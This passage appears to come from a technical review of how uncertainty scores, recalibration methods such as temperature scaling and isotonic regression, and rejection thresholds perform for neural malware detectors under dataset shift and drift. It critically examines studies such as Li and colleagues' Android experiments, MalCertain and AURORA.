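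The variational version lowered the accuracy of all four detectors. In MultimodalNN, it raised the share of malware missed from 2.2% to 8.5%. A designer who had only this test would probably have discarded the variational version.

Since 88% of the Drebin apps are benign, these averages mostly reflect benign apps. Li and colleagues therefore also computed each measure separately for each class and weighted the two equally. The balanced NLL of the single DeepDrebin network was 0.329, more than three times the ordinary figure, because its probabilities were much worse for malware.

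### Apps from another source

The same detectors did far worse on apps from VirusShare. The table shows the percentage of apps that Li and colleagues' detectors labelled correctly when no predictions were rejected. It omits temperature scaling, which does not change the labels.

| Detector | Single network, Drebin | Single network, VirusShare | Dropout, VirusShare | Variational, VirusShare | Ensemble, VirusShare | Weighted ensemble, VirusShare |
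|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 99.28 | 63.96 | 74.39 | 82.69 | 61.76 | 59.49 |
| MultimodalNN | 99.20 | 69.02 | 64.38 | 58.17 | 72.66 | 61.73 |
| DeepDroid | 98.41 | 52.85 | 65.50 | 56.57 | 56.57 | 64.11 |
| Droidetec | 98.17 | 59.98 | 64.99 | 65.30 | 63.83 | 62.26 |

For DeepDrebin, the variational version had the lowest accuracy without shift and by far the highest with it, while the ensemble did slightly worse than a single network. No treatment was reliable across detectors. The variational version raised DeepDrebin's accuracy by 19 points but lowered MultimodalNN's by 11, and the ensemble was the most accurate version of MultimodalNN. Dropout had the highest average accuracy over the four detectors (67%, compared with 61% for the single networks), but it also lowered MultimodalNN's accuracy. The variational and ensemble entries for DeepDroid have the same accuracy and balanced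 accuracy but differ in their other scores, so the matching values may be a copying error.

Li and colleagues suggest that the variational DeepDrebin gained from regularisation as well as from better probabilities. They warn that the method needs a suitable prior, which makes success with one network hard to repeat with another. The VirusShare apps date from 2013 and the Drebin apps are older, so some of the loss may be due to drift.

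Accuracy is misleading here because 97% of the VirusShare apps are malicious. A detector that labelled every app malicious would be 97.3% accurate, better than all 24 combinations. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on malicious apps and its accuracy on benign apps, would be 50%.

The two measures can also disagree about real detectors. DeepDrebin's ensemble had a lower accuracy than the single network (61.76% against 63.96%) but a higher balanced accuracy (78.04% against 77.59%). These percentages imply that the ensemble missed about 290 more malicious apps and raised about 11 fewer false alarms. The 11 outweigh the 290 in balanced accuracy because it gives both classes equal weight and only 340 of the apps are benign.

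The probabilities were poor too. The NLL of the single DeepDrebin network rose from 0.10 to 5.52, and that of the ensemble from 0.06 to 3.43. A detector that gave every app a probability of 0.5 would have an NLL of 0.69 with natural logarithms, or 1 with base 2. Of the 24 combinations, only the variational DeepDrebin, at 0.64, had an NLL below either figure.

### Removing the uncertain apps

To test rejection, Li and colleagues removed every app whose predictive entropy exceeded a threshold and measured accuracy on the rest, for a range of thresholds. If the score is useful, accuracy rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Accuracy barely changed for the single networks, because they gave many apps an entropy of zero and no threshold can remove those apps. DeepDrebin gained much more from its variational version and from dropout than from ensembles. Ensembles helped the other three detectors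 somewhat, especially among apps with an entropy below 0.3.

The mix of classes can also distort these curves. In an invented set of 970 malicious and 30 benign apps, a detector that correctly labels 600 of the malicious apps and 27 of the benign ones has an accuracy of 62.7% and a balanced accuracy of 75.9%. If a strict threshold rejects every app except 300 correctly labeled malicious apps and the three benign apps wrongly flagged as malicious, accuracy on the accepted apps rises to 99%. Balanced accuracy falls to 50% because the detector labels all the accepted apps malicious.

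Li and colleagues checked the effect of the class mix by also plotting balanced accuracy. The trends were similar except for two detectors with temperature scaling, so the class mix doesn't account for the benefit they found.

The comparison uses the same entropy threshold for each treatment rather than the same coverage (the share of apps accepted). A variational network tends to give higher entropies, so at a threshold of 0.3 it may accept far fewer apps than an ensemble does. Part of its higher accuracy could come from labelling only the easy apps. An operator with a fixed number of analysts to review rejected apps needs a comparison at equal coverage.

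The choice of score seems to have mattered less than the choice of network. For 2,000 random VirusShare apps, Li and colleagues also measured disagreement in two ways, by the standard deviation of the ten outputs and by their average KL divergence from the mean (the mutual information). Both were closely related to predictive entropy in the variational and ensemble versions of DeepDrebin, so under this shift a threshold on disagreement would probably reject many of the same apps as a threshold on entropy.

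### Packed Windows programs

Yumlembam and colleagues trained on EMBER and tested on later months of EMBER, on the BODMAS collection from 2020, and on a collection from UCSB that consists mainly of packed malware. Packing compresses or encrypts a program, which then unpacks itself when it runs, so a static detector sees little of the real code. Packed files are therefore a severe test for a detector trained mostly on other files.

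Yumlembam and colleagues rejected files by inductive conformal evaluation, which compares a new file's score with the scores of held-out files and rejects the file if it looks too unusual for its predicted class. The rate of incorrect acceptance on the UCSB files was 22.8% when the score came from a model's probability and 16% when it came from the uncertainty of an ensemble of neural networks. They also introduced a new way of choosing the thresholds, which balances the correct labels accepted against the wrong labels rejected, so the ensemble may not account for the whole improvement.

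Predictive entropy and expected entropy were the most helpful scores. This is surprising because unfamiliar files should mainly raise mutual information. Perhaps packed files make each network less certain without making the networks disagree much.

### Correcting labels instead of rejecting them

Every rejected file costs an analyst time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *MalCertain*, a separate group despite the shared surname, used uncertainty to correct the label automatically. Their system works in four steps:

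1. Train a base detector, such as DeepDrebin, on benign apps and 5,794 malicious ones from two collections, MalGenome and MalRadar.
2. Run it on a second labelled set, with 5,560 malicious apps from Drebin and as many benign ones. Run five groups of related models on the same apps, and compute nine statistics of each group's outputs, such as the standard deviation and the gap between the highest output and the mean.
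3. Train a second classifier, the correction model, to predict from these statistics whether the base detector's label is wrong.
4. On new apps, reverse the base detector's label if the correction model predicts that it is wrong.

Of the five groups, one uses dropout, one variational inference, one a deep ensemble and one a weighted ensemble. The fifth consists of five copies of the network, each of which stopped training at a different time.

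For the test, Li, Xu and colleagues used 2,000 malicious apps from another collection, AMD, and about as many benign ones. More than half of the malware in AMD is adware, compared with about 0.06% in MalRadar, so the source changes substantially. The test doesn't cover later years, because no date separates the collections. The base detector was 71.20% accurate. It missed 56% of the malware but mislabelled only 1.7% of the benign apps.

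The raw scores separated right from wrong labels well. With the variational network, the scores were zero for roughly 75% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones. In the AMD test, 1,151 of 3,996 labels (29%) were wrong. If the same shares hold there, a detector that rejected every app with a score above zero would label about 56% of the apps and get about 5% of those wrong. On that assumption, even a score that only separated zero from positive values would have a failure AUROC of about 0.83.

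The best model for correcting DeepDrebin's labels was a support vector machine. It flagged 793 labels as wrong, of which 734 were. Reversing all 793 raised accuracy to 88.09%, and reversing only the flagged "benign" labels raised it to 89.06%. If the 793 apps had gone to analysts instead, DeepDrebin would have labelled the other 80% of the apps with an error rate of 13%.

Li, Xu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 21%, which matches the results for DeepDrebin when the system reverses only "benign" labels. The same calculation for MultimodalNN gives 14%. The comparison also favours MalCertain, because the correction model learns from labelled apps that the base detector never saw. When the researchers retrained DeepDrebin on both sets of apps, its accuracy rose to 83.68%, and the average advantage of correction shrank to 3%. Of the four kinds of correction model, the one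 that uses nearest neighbours did slightly worse than retraining unless it reversed only "benign" labels.

Correction looks better than retraining when labels are scarce. With a tenth of the second set, retraining gave 82.21% and correction with the support vector machine gave 89.94%. An operator might therefore use a small batch of newly labelled apps for a correction model until there are enough to retrain on.

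However, the test conditions favor this approach. Half of the apps are malicious and nearly all the errors are missed malware, so reversing an uncertain "benign" label is usually right. On a stream of mostly benign apps, the same rule would create more false alarms for each piece of malware it caught. The approach also takes 0.0125 seconds per app, 50 times as long as the base detector.

A second headline figure, 94.38% accuracy on evasion samples, depends heavily on the setup. It comes from one set of 800 samples, with MultimodalNN and a support vector machine. A random forest reached 2.13% on the same samples. Li, Cheng and Wang repeat both headline figures in a journal version in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*.

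### Apps from later years

To study drift, Li and colleagues used AndroZoo, a repository of apps from stores such as Google Play. Their sample has 12,735 malicious and 116,993 benign apps from 2014 to 2016. They trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016.

Balanced accuracy fell and balanced NLL rose as the apps became newer. Ensembles improved three of the four detectors in the first months, but the advantage then faded. The variational MultimodalNN held up best, but its balanced accuracy was only about 80%. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to ordinary software changes, as Google updates Android's functions and developers update their apps to use them.

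Entropy did not rise to match the fall in balanced accuracy. Most of the apps from 2015 and 2016 had low entropy in 22 of the 24 combinations, all except the variational versions of DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN. Low entropy on most apps can be reasonable, because 90% of the apps are benign and the detectors label most of those correctly. Apps with higher entropy also had lower accuracy, so the scores carried some information about errors. But the fall in balanced accuracy means the detectors were missing more malware or raising more false alarms, and few apps had scores high enough to be candidates for rejection.

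After rejection, the variational MultimodalNN had a high accuracy but not a high balanced accuracy, because it labelled most benign apps correctly but did badly on malware until the threshold approached 0.9. The mix of classes skews accuracy in the opposite direction from VirusShare, since a detector that called every app benign would be about 90% accurate. Without rejection, this network had the best balanced accuracy of all, partly because it correctly labelled many apps with a high entropy. A strict threshold would send those apps to analysts, who would spend time confirming correct labels.

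Li and colleagues draw conclusions from these tests that are hard to reconcile. In the abstract, they write that uncertainty scores do help a detector stay reliable when new files differ from the training data. But after the test on later years, they conclude that calibrated detectors cannot cope effectively with shift over time, although variational inference is promising. In their conference slides, they observe that uncertainty grows over time and conclude that it can be used to detect dataset shift.

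The statements are easier to reconcile if we separate using a score to warn an operator that the incoming files have changed from using it to reject individual files. Suppose the average entropy rises from 0.05 to 0.10 bits over a year. With thousands of apps a month, a monitoring program would easily detect the change, and the operator would know to retrain. At a rejection threshold of 0.5, though, nearly all the apps could still pass, including most of the missed malware. The slides are about the warning. The abstract's claim holds for rejection in the best cases on VirusShare, especially the variational DeepDrebin. For rejection under drift, the pessimistic conclusion follows from the experiment.

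*McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark of Android apps from 2013 to 2025, compares the entropy of a detector's predictions on apps whose labels changed after the first annotation with the entropy on the rest. In 2016, the average entropy for a detector with static features was 0.479 on the relabelled apps and 0.340 on the others. Detectors that used the app's graph structure or its behaviour showed similar gaps. By 2023–2025 the gap had nearly disappeared.

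*McNdroid* advises caution about this trend because the later years contain fewer relabelled apps. A changed label also shows that an app was hard to judge, not that the app itself drifted, and a reject option ought to pass such apps to an analyst.

### Later Windows files and new malware families

Nguyen and colleagues studied Windows files with several kinds of model. Their EMBER data contains 600,000 labelled files for training and 200,000 for testing, and all the test files first appeared after the training files.

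Their main result is for detection without rejection. On the Sophos collection, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, earlier methods would be expected to find 69% of the malware, and the best ensemble found 80%. Averaging the networks' scores helps at such low rates because it suppresses false alarms that only one network would raise. Suppose one of five networks gives a harmless file a score of 0.999 and the other four give it 0.2, while all five give a malicious file 0.97. The first network alone would need a threshold above 0.999 to avoid the false alarm, so it would miss the malicious file. The average scores are 0.36 for the harmless file and 0.97 for the malicious one, so a threshold of 0.9 separates them.

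At this target rate, the ensemble of five neural networks detected 80.2% of the malware, with 12 false alarms among 2.8 million benign files. Adding the uncertainty terms to the malware score raised detection only to 80.5%. Almost all of the gain over earlier methods therefore comes from averaging the networks' predictions, and it provides little evidence about whether the uncertainty scores are good enough for rejecting predictions.

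Nguyen and colleagues chose the threshold on validation files. Earlier studies often chose it on the test files, which an operator cannot do, and this can change the measured detection rate by more than 30%. They also advise against trusting a result if the number of test files times the target rate is below 100. For the Sophos test set of 4.2 million files and a target rate of 1 in 100,000, the product is 42, so by their rule the 80% is a rough estimate.

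The evidence for rejection is that wrong predictions mostly had higher uncertainty than correct ones on both collections, in the distributions of both mutual information and expected entropy. Nguyen and colleagues propose sending the most uncertain files to analysts. Yumlembam and colleagues object that the study did not compare these scores with a simple probability threshold, which an operator would use without an ensemble.

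Of the 200,000 EMBER test files, 363 belong to malware families that do not occur in the training set. The ensemble of boosted trees and MalConv with dropout gave mostly high uncertainty on these files and mostly low uncertainty on families seen in training. This is some of the most direct evidence that scores rise on unfamiliar malware, but it rests on few files. Because such files are so rare, rejecting uncertain predictions would also be an inefficient way to look for new families. If a threshold rejected 60% of the new-family files and 10% of all the others, for example, analysts would receive about 20,200 files, of which 218, or 1%, would be from new families. The rejected files could still be worth examining for the detector's other mistakes.

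The third model, Bayesian logistic regression, mostly did not give higher uncertainty to the new families. It checks a file for 94,225 short byte sequences, adds up one weight for each sequence it finds, and applies dropout over 16 passes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model is too simple for its predictions to differ much between passes. In the extreme case of a file with none of the sequences, dropout has nothing to remove, so all 16 passes give the same prediction and the mutual information is zero.

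## Does recalibrating the probabilities improve rejection?

Ensembles and Bayesian networks need extra training or extra passes for every file. Recalibration takes much less computation because it keeps the trained network and adjusts only its output probabilities. It improves rejection only if it changes which files have the lowest confidence, and the most common method does not do this for a single malware detector.

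### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, traced part of the overconfidence of neural networks to training. Once a network labels almost all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its loss by raising its confidence. They proposed temperature scaling as a remedy. It works on the logit z, the number that the sigmoid σ turns into a probability:

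1. Train the network as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on labelled validation files that were not used for training, and record the logits.
3. Find the positive number T (the temperature) for which the probabilities σ(z/T) have the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on those files.
4. Divide the logit of every later file by T.

A temperature above 1 moves all probabilities towards 0.5. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, fitting this single number cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. An older method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, and outputs σ(az + b).

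Isotonic regression assumes no such formula. It sorts the validation files by score and fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error against their labels. Suppose five files have scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and labels of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means malicious. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the method merges those two files and gives both their average label, 0.5. The recalibrated probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) likens this to binning, with the data determining the edges of the bins. Guo and colleagues got a lower ECE from temperature scaling on most of their datasets, even though isotonic regression is more flexible.

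Both methods assume that the validation files resemble the files the detector will later classify. Li and colleagues tested temperature scaling on their four Android detectors, using validation apps from the Drebin collection, which also supplied the training apps. DeepDrebin mislabels under 1% of Drebin apps but 36% of VirusShare apps, and a temperature fitted to Drebin does not account for the higher error rate on VirusShare.

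### Why the same files stay the most uncertain

With two classes, the confidence in the chosen label is σ(|z|/T). Whatever the temperature, a file with a larger |z| has a higher confidence. Entropy falls as confidence rises, so it gives the same ranking in reverse. Here are three invented files:

| Logit | Label | Confidence before scaling | Confidence with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | malicious | 0.982 | 0.881 |
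| −3 | benign | 0.953 | 0.818 |
| 1 | malicious | 0.731 | 0.622 |

The order is the same in both columns, but a detector that accepts only labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 accepts two files before scaling and none after. Scaling lowers the coverage at this threshold without improving the choice of which files to reject. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 would restore the original decisions for these and all other files.

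If an operator sets the threshold by analysts' capacity, dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change which apps are in the queue. In the simulation by Herzog and colleagues, the threshold comes from the ranking of recent scores, and the division leaves that ranking the same.

Temperature scaling can change the ranking of inputs by confidence when there are three or more classes, as in a detector that names the malware family. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of one input with logits (−2, −3, −3) and another with (0, −0.1, −3). The first has higher confidence at T = 1 (0.576 against 0.512) but lower confidence at T = 3 (0.411 against 0.428). They expect such swaps to be rare because only finely tuned logits produce them.

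### Adjustments that do change the order

In an ensemble, either the average or each member's logit before averaging can be scaled. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for the second option with Monte Carlo dropout, where every pass has its own logits. Scaling each logit can change the order of files by confidence. Suppose two networks give one file logits of 8 and −0.5, and both give another file 1.2. The average probabilities are 0.69 and 0.77, so the second file has the higher confidence. Dividing each logit by T = 2 changes the averages to 0.71 and 0.65, so the first file now has the higher confidence. If disagreement is a sign of error, this change is for the worse, because the networks disagree about the first file.

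Isotonic regression creates ties by giving files with different scores the same probability. In the five-file example, the scores 0.3 and 0.4 both became 0.5, so no threshold can separate them. Ties among the most confident predictions do more harm. If the 5,000 validation files with the lowest malware scores are all benign, isotonic regression gives every later file in that score range a probability of 0, including any malware. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning, which also creates ties, and recommend storing scores at high numerical precision to avoid them.

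Adjustments that treat the two classes differently also change the order. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −2 changes the logits of three files from 4, −3 and 1 to 2, −5 and −1. The ranking from most to least likely malware is unchanged, but the second file, labeled benign, now has the highest confidence, and the third file's label switches to benign. A monotone adjustment of the malware probability is therefore guaranteed to preserve the ranking by uncertainty only if it treats both sides of 0.5 symmetrically, as temperature scaling does. The new order is not necessarily better. Rabanser and Papernot cite experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues in which scaling each class separately consistently made the ranking of errors worse.

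### Ranking error

Rabanser and Papernot proved that, at any coverage, the gap in accuracy between a real rejection rule and an oracle is at most the sum of noise in the labels, the classifier's distance from the best possible one, and ranking error. A finite test set, imperfect training and dataset shift add further terms to this sum.

Let η(x) be the true probability that the classifier's label for x is correct. The ranking error at coverage c is the average η over the fraction c of inputs with the highest η, minus the average η over the inputs the classifier actually accepts. Suppose four files have η of 0.99, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and at 50% coverage the detector accepts the first and third. The ranking error is 0.945 − 0.845 = 0.10. Recalibration that preserves the order could make the stated confidence of the two accepted files exactly 0.99 and 0.7, but the detector would still accept the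 file at 0.7 and reject the one at 0.9.

Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on CIFAR-100 agree with this. Temperature scaling lowered ECE for all three network designs but left E-AURC, the excess error averaged over all coverages, largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced E-AURC most, because averaging several networks reorders the inputs. Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, this network provided information about errors that was missing from a single network's confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but it added little to the ensemble's confidence. The gap also widened as they distorted images more strongly. This evidence all comes from images and toy data, although the argument about order holds for any classifier.

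A recent experiment on Windows programs shows the same limit. Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, tested language models that read a text description of a program and return a probability for each possible answer to a question. They recalibrated each kind of score with whichever of Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling worked best on validation files. They then looked for a band of scores to reject that would keep the error on the remaining files at 1%, weighting both classes equally. The AUROC column gives the probability that a malicious file scores above a benign one.

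| Source of the score | AUROC | ECE before | ECE after | Test files labelled | Error among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's direct answer to "is this malware?" | 0.719 | 0.369 | 0.048 | none | – |
| Logistic model on extracted facts | 0.990 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 74.8% | 1.49% |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal features | 0.994 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 92.4% | 1.32% |

Recalibration removed most of the direct answer's calibration error, but no band met the target on the validation files because malicious and benign programs still had overlapping scores. The direct answer is also a much weaker detector, so the table does not separate the effect of ranking error from that of accuracy.

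Adjusting the scores or the threshold does matter when the scores as a whole have shifted. Basciano and colleagues compressed their language model's weights to five bits so that it would fit on a laptop. The AUROC fell only from 0.992 to 0.983, but the scores shifted towards benign, and the share of malware caught at the old threshold dropped from 90% to 52%. They recommend fitting a new threshold for each deployment, which requires labelled validation files.

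### Temperature scaling on Android apps

Li and colleagues fitted their temperatures on Drebin and applied them to VirusShare. Each cell gives the value before and after scaling.

| Detector | Accuracy, both | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 63.96% | 5.52 → 1.65 | 0.359 → 0.363 |
| MultimodalNN | 69.02% | 4.05 → 1.45 | 0.306 → 0.303 |
| DeepDroid | 52.85% | 3.44 → 2.09 | 0.463 → 0.460 |
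| Droidetec | 59.98% | 2.22 → 1.66 | 0.389 → 0.390 |

NLL falls sharply while ECE stays almost the same because the two measures respond very differently to confident mistakes. A malicious app with a logit of −15 has a predicted malware probability of 0.0000003 and adds 15 to the total NLL. With T = 3, its logit is −5 and its probability 0.007, so it adds only 5. This change has a negligible effect on ECE, because both probabilities are almost equally far from 1. If a detector outputs only 0 and 1, its ECE equals its error rate, and DeepDrebin's ECE of 0.359 is very close to its error rate of 0.360. Scaling made the mistakes less extreme, but it did not help distinguish them from correct predictions.

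In Li and colleagues' rejection curves, temperature scaling with a strict entropy threshold brought three of the four detectors to almost 100% accuracy on the accepted apps, while the unscaled networks barely improved. This seems to contradict the argument about order, but it is partly because the same threshold accepts fewer apps after scaling. Rounding probably contributes too, since dividing the logits by T can separate apps that the unscaled network had tied at an entropy of zero. Ranking files by |z| directly would give the same benefit without recalibration. The fourth detector, DeepDroid, became less accurate on the accepted apps, which Li and colleagues attribute to mislabelled apps that kept a high confidence.

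### Measures that weight the classes equally

Besides balanced NLL, Li and colleagues used a balanced Brier score, which also weights the two classes equally, and unweighted ECE, which weights every probability bin equally no matter how few apps it contains.

The ordinary and balanced NLL together give the average NLL for each class. On Drebin, DeepDrebin's NLL of 0.100 and balanced NLL of 0.329 imply averages of about 0.03 for benign apps and 0.63 for malicious ones. After temperature scaling, the NLL is 0.052 and the balanced NLL is 0.109, which imply 0.03 and 0.18, so the whole improvement came from malicious apps.

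Because of the class mix, a detector can score well on ECE and NLL even if it gives every app the same malware probability. If that probability is 0.116 for every Drebin app, the share of malware in the collection, the detector's ECE is 0 and its NLL is 0.36, better than the 0.69 for always answering 0.5. Its balanced NLL is 1.14, which is worse than 0.69. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, relies mainly on the Brier score and NLL because a constant prediction that matches the share of positive labels can get an excellent ECE.

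The balanced measures also have drawbacks. Balanced NLL is lowest for probabilities that would be right if half the apps were malicious, so it penalises a detector that is correctly calibrated for a stream with 10% malware. Unweighted ECE can depend on a handful of apps, because most apps fall into the lowest and highest bins, leaving few in the others. On Drebin, unweighted ECE was 0.160 for DeepDrebin's ensemble and 0.104 for the single network, although the ensemble improved both versions of NLL.

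### When only the share of malware changes

Calibration can fail even if malicious and benign apps each look exactly as they did in training. Let p be the share of malware in the training data and q the share in use. If only the share changes, a situation known as label shift, Bayes' rule gives the correction

new odds = old odds × [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)],

where the odds are the probability of malware divided by the probability of benign. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, writes the same rule in terms of probabilities. Malware makes up 11.6% of Drebin and 97.3% of VirusShare, so the correction multiplies the odds by about 277. An app with a calibrated probability of 0.5 on Drebin should get 277/278, or 0.996, on VirusShare.

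Multiplying the odds by 277 adds 5.6 to every logit, which is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = 5.6. This preserves the ranking from benign to malicious, so the AUROC for detection stays the same, as Tasche notes. But it changes which apps are uncertain. The apps now closest to 0.5 are those that the original detector scored at 0.0036 and labelled benign with a confidence above 0.99. A detector that kept the old probabilities would send analysts apps that are almost certainly malware and accept its predictions for the uncertain ones.

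The proportion of malware in VirusShare depends on how the collection was assembled. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that class mixes unlike those in real use inflate published results. More ordinary changes in the mix also matter. If malware falls from 10% to 5% of incoming apps, a calibrated malware probability of 0.5 should become 0.32.

The change in the share of malware explains little of DeepDrebin's failure on VirusShare. If only the share had changed, the detector would still have missed 3.9% of the malware and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the benign apps, and its accuracy would have been about 96% instead of 64%. Balanced accuracy, which does not depend on the share, fell from 97.9% to 77.6%. The apps within each class had also changed, so the correction above would not have restored calibration.

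### Recalibrating with few or no labels

An operator seldom knows the new share of malware, but can estimate it without labels. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes a widely used method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. The method starts with the training share, corrects all the probabilities for it, and takes their average as the new estimate of the share. It then corrects the original probabilities with that estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presents a recent method for the same task, which assumes that the features within each class have not changed.

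The starting probabilities must also be calibrated for the share of malware that the correction starts from. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out that for a model used without task-specific training, this is the share implied by the model's own outputs, not the share in any training set. The correction can't change a probability of exactly zero, because multiplying odds of zero by 277 still gives zero. DeepDrebin labelled about 62% of the VirusShare apps malicious. If all its outputs were 0 or 1, the repeated correction would leave the estimated share at about 62%, although the true share is 97%.

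Other methods assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of files changes but a file with given features is as likely to be malware as before. They train a second classifier to tell old files from new ones, and use it to give more weight to the labelled validation files that resemble the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* lists the further condition that the old data must cover the range of the new. A new malware family built on functions that no old app used violates this condition, because there are no similar old files to weight. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) objects that these methods use the new files only to compute the weights and still calibrate on the old ones.

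Some methods replace labels with another source of information about accuracy. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) needs a second model that is already roughly calibrated, and suggests using a small labelled set to choose one if there is no other basis for the choice. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) derives a correction from an estimate of the network's accuracy on the new data, so the correction is only as reliable as that estimate. Moreo proved more generally that a perfect method for calibration, for estimating class shares or for predicting accuracy under shift would also solve the other two problems. Calibrating a detector on new, unlabelled malware is therefore no easier than finding its error rate on that malware.

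Even a successful correction may not help rejection. LasCal, one of the label-shift methods that Moreo reviews, uses the unlabelled files to choose a better temperature. For a single network with two classes, changing the temperature does not change the order in which files are rejected.

Labels from analysts could support a richer correction, but analysts receive only the files the detector rejected, so their labels don't cover confident mistakes, which the detector accepted. To find these mistakes, the operator would also have to send analysts a random sample of accepted files.

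## Does the score still find the errors after months of drift?

Li and colleagues tested their Android detectors on later years without retraining them. In practice, operators retrain a detector as analysts label new apps, which changes both its predicted labels and its uncertainty scores. AURORA, an evaluation framework by Herzog and colleagues, tracks both through three years of monthly retraining. Its October 2026 version compares sixteen scores.

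### Three years of monthly updates

The main test uses 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. An app counts as malicious if at least two antivirus scanners flag it, and the collection, Hypercube, leaves out apps with exactly one detection. Every detector reads the same Drebin features and starts with 67,953 labelled apps from 2021. From January 2022, each month has three steps:

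1. The detector labels the month's apps and gives each one an uncertainty score.
2. It receives the true labels of the 400 apps it was least certain about.
3. It trains again with the new labels. DeepDrebin, for example, keeps its weights and continues training on the 5,000 most recently labelled apps.

Herzog and colleagues used the first six months only to set the first rejection threshold, and averaged the results for the remaining 30 months over five random seeds. They simulated rejection separately, so rejected apps add no labels to the training data. A workload of 400 labels and 400 rejections a month seems realistic, since *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an average company can review 80 files a day, or about 2,400 a month.

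For most of the neural networks, the score comes from plain softmax confidence, the probability of the chosen label. With two outputs, z₀ for benign and z₁ for malicious, Herzog and colleagues compute the uncertainty as

2 / (1 + e^|z₁ − z₀|).

This formula avoids the ties that rounded probabilities would create among very confident apps.

### Most errors never reach the analysts

The sixteen scores come from ten detectors, two of which have two scores each, and from four conformal versions of Drebin and DeepDrebin. The conformal versions use credibility, the share of calibration files of the predicted class that look at least as unusual as the new file. Three of the other detectors need a short introduction:

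- DRMD learns to label apps by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct labels and penalties for wrong ones.
- HCC learns a representation in which apps of the same class lie close together. Its second score, the pseudo-loss, rises when an app lies far from labelled apps that share its predicted label, or near apps with the other label.
- CADE divides the training apps into groups, such as malware families. Its distance score measures how unusual an app's position is relative to the best-fitting group.

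The table shows eight of the sixteen scores. The last column gives the change in F1, in percentage points, when the detector rejects its uncertain predictions.

| Detector and score | F1, no rejection | E-AURC × 100 | Share of errors among the 400 most uncertain apps | Failure AUROC, first → last six months | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, softmax | 38.5% | 4.53 | 30.3% | 0.72 → 0.65 | −7.4 |
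| DeepDrebin, cross-conformal | 38.4% | 4.70 | 26.7% | 0.71 → 0.61 | +7.0 |
| Random forest | 37.8% | 4.99 | 29.6% | 0.72 → 0.64 | −13.0 |
| HCC, softmax | 39.1% | 5.36 | 27.4% | 0.64 → 0.65 | −13.3 |
| DRMD | 43.5% | 5.41 | 30.6% | 0.74 → 0.62 | +0.1 |
| MalCertain | 29.7% | 6.35 | 28.4% | 0.67 → 0.64 | −5.0 |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | 39.1% | 7.12 | 17.2% | 0.62 → 0.48 | +4.1 |
| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 8.20 | 18.0% | 0.56 → 0.51 | +4.2 |

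DRMD is the best detector by F1, but DeepDrebin's plain softmax confidence has the best E-AURC of all sixteen scores. Ranking predictions by that confidence gives an error that is, on average, 4.53 percentage points higher than a perfect ranking would give.

No score places more than 30.6% of a month's errors among the 400 most uncertain apps, while a random choice of 400 would include 11.7%. If 3,400 apps arrive in a month and the detector gets 8.1% of them wrong, the typical rate in this test, it makes about 275 errors. With DeepDrebin, where the share is 30.3%, analysts who review the 400 most uncertain apps find 83 of those errors. The other 192 remain among the 3,000 accepted apps, so the error rate falls only from 8.1% to 6.4%. A perfect ranking would have put all 275 errors among the 400 apps reviewed.

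Some scores are least reliable on the apps they rank as most certain. Among the 1% of apps that CADE's distance score ranks as most certain, 16.8% of the predicted labels are wrong, which is twice the overall rate. For DRMD, 13.0% are wrong. CADE's score relies on the assumption that errors lie far from the known groups, but in this test they were concentrated at ordinary distances. An app can resemble the training data and still get the wrong label, so a score that measures unfamiliarity can miss the error.

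### Detectors get worse without becoming less certain

F1 fell over the 30 months for all sixteen combinations of detector and score, with every seed. The median slope over all pairs of months was a loss of 0.81 to 1.61 points a month, with DeepDrebin losing 1.23. Thirteen of the sixteen scores also got worse at ranking errors, twelve of them with every seed. DeepDrebin's failure AUROC fell from 0.72 in the first six months to 0.65 in the last six, which is still better than chance. HCC's pseudo-loss ended at 0.48, slightly worse than chance. The three exceptions were the softmax scores of HCC and CADE and TIF, a detector trained to rely on features that stay stable over time. All three started at 0.64 or lower.

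More labels help only a little. With 50 labels a month instead of 400, DeepDrebin's E-AURC was 5.07 and its failure AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.62. Herzog and colleagues ran the experiments with fewer labels separately, so the comparison is approximate.

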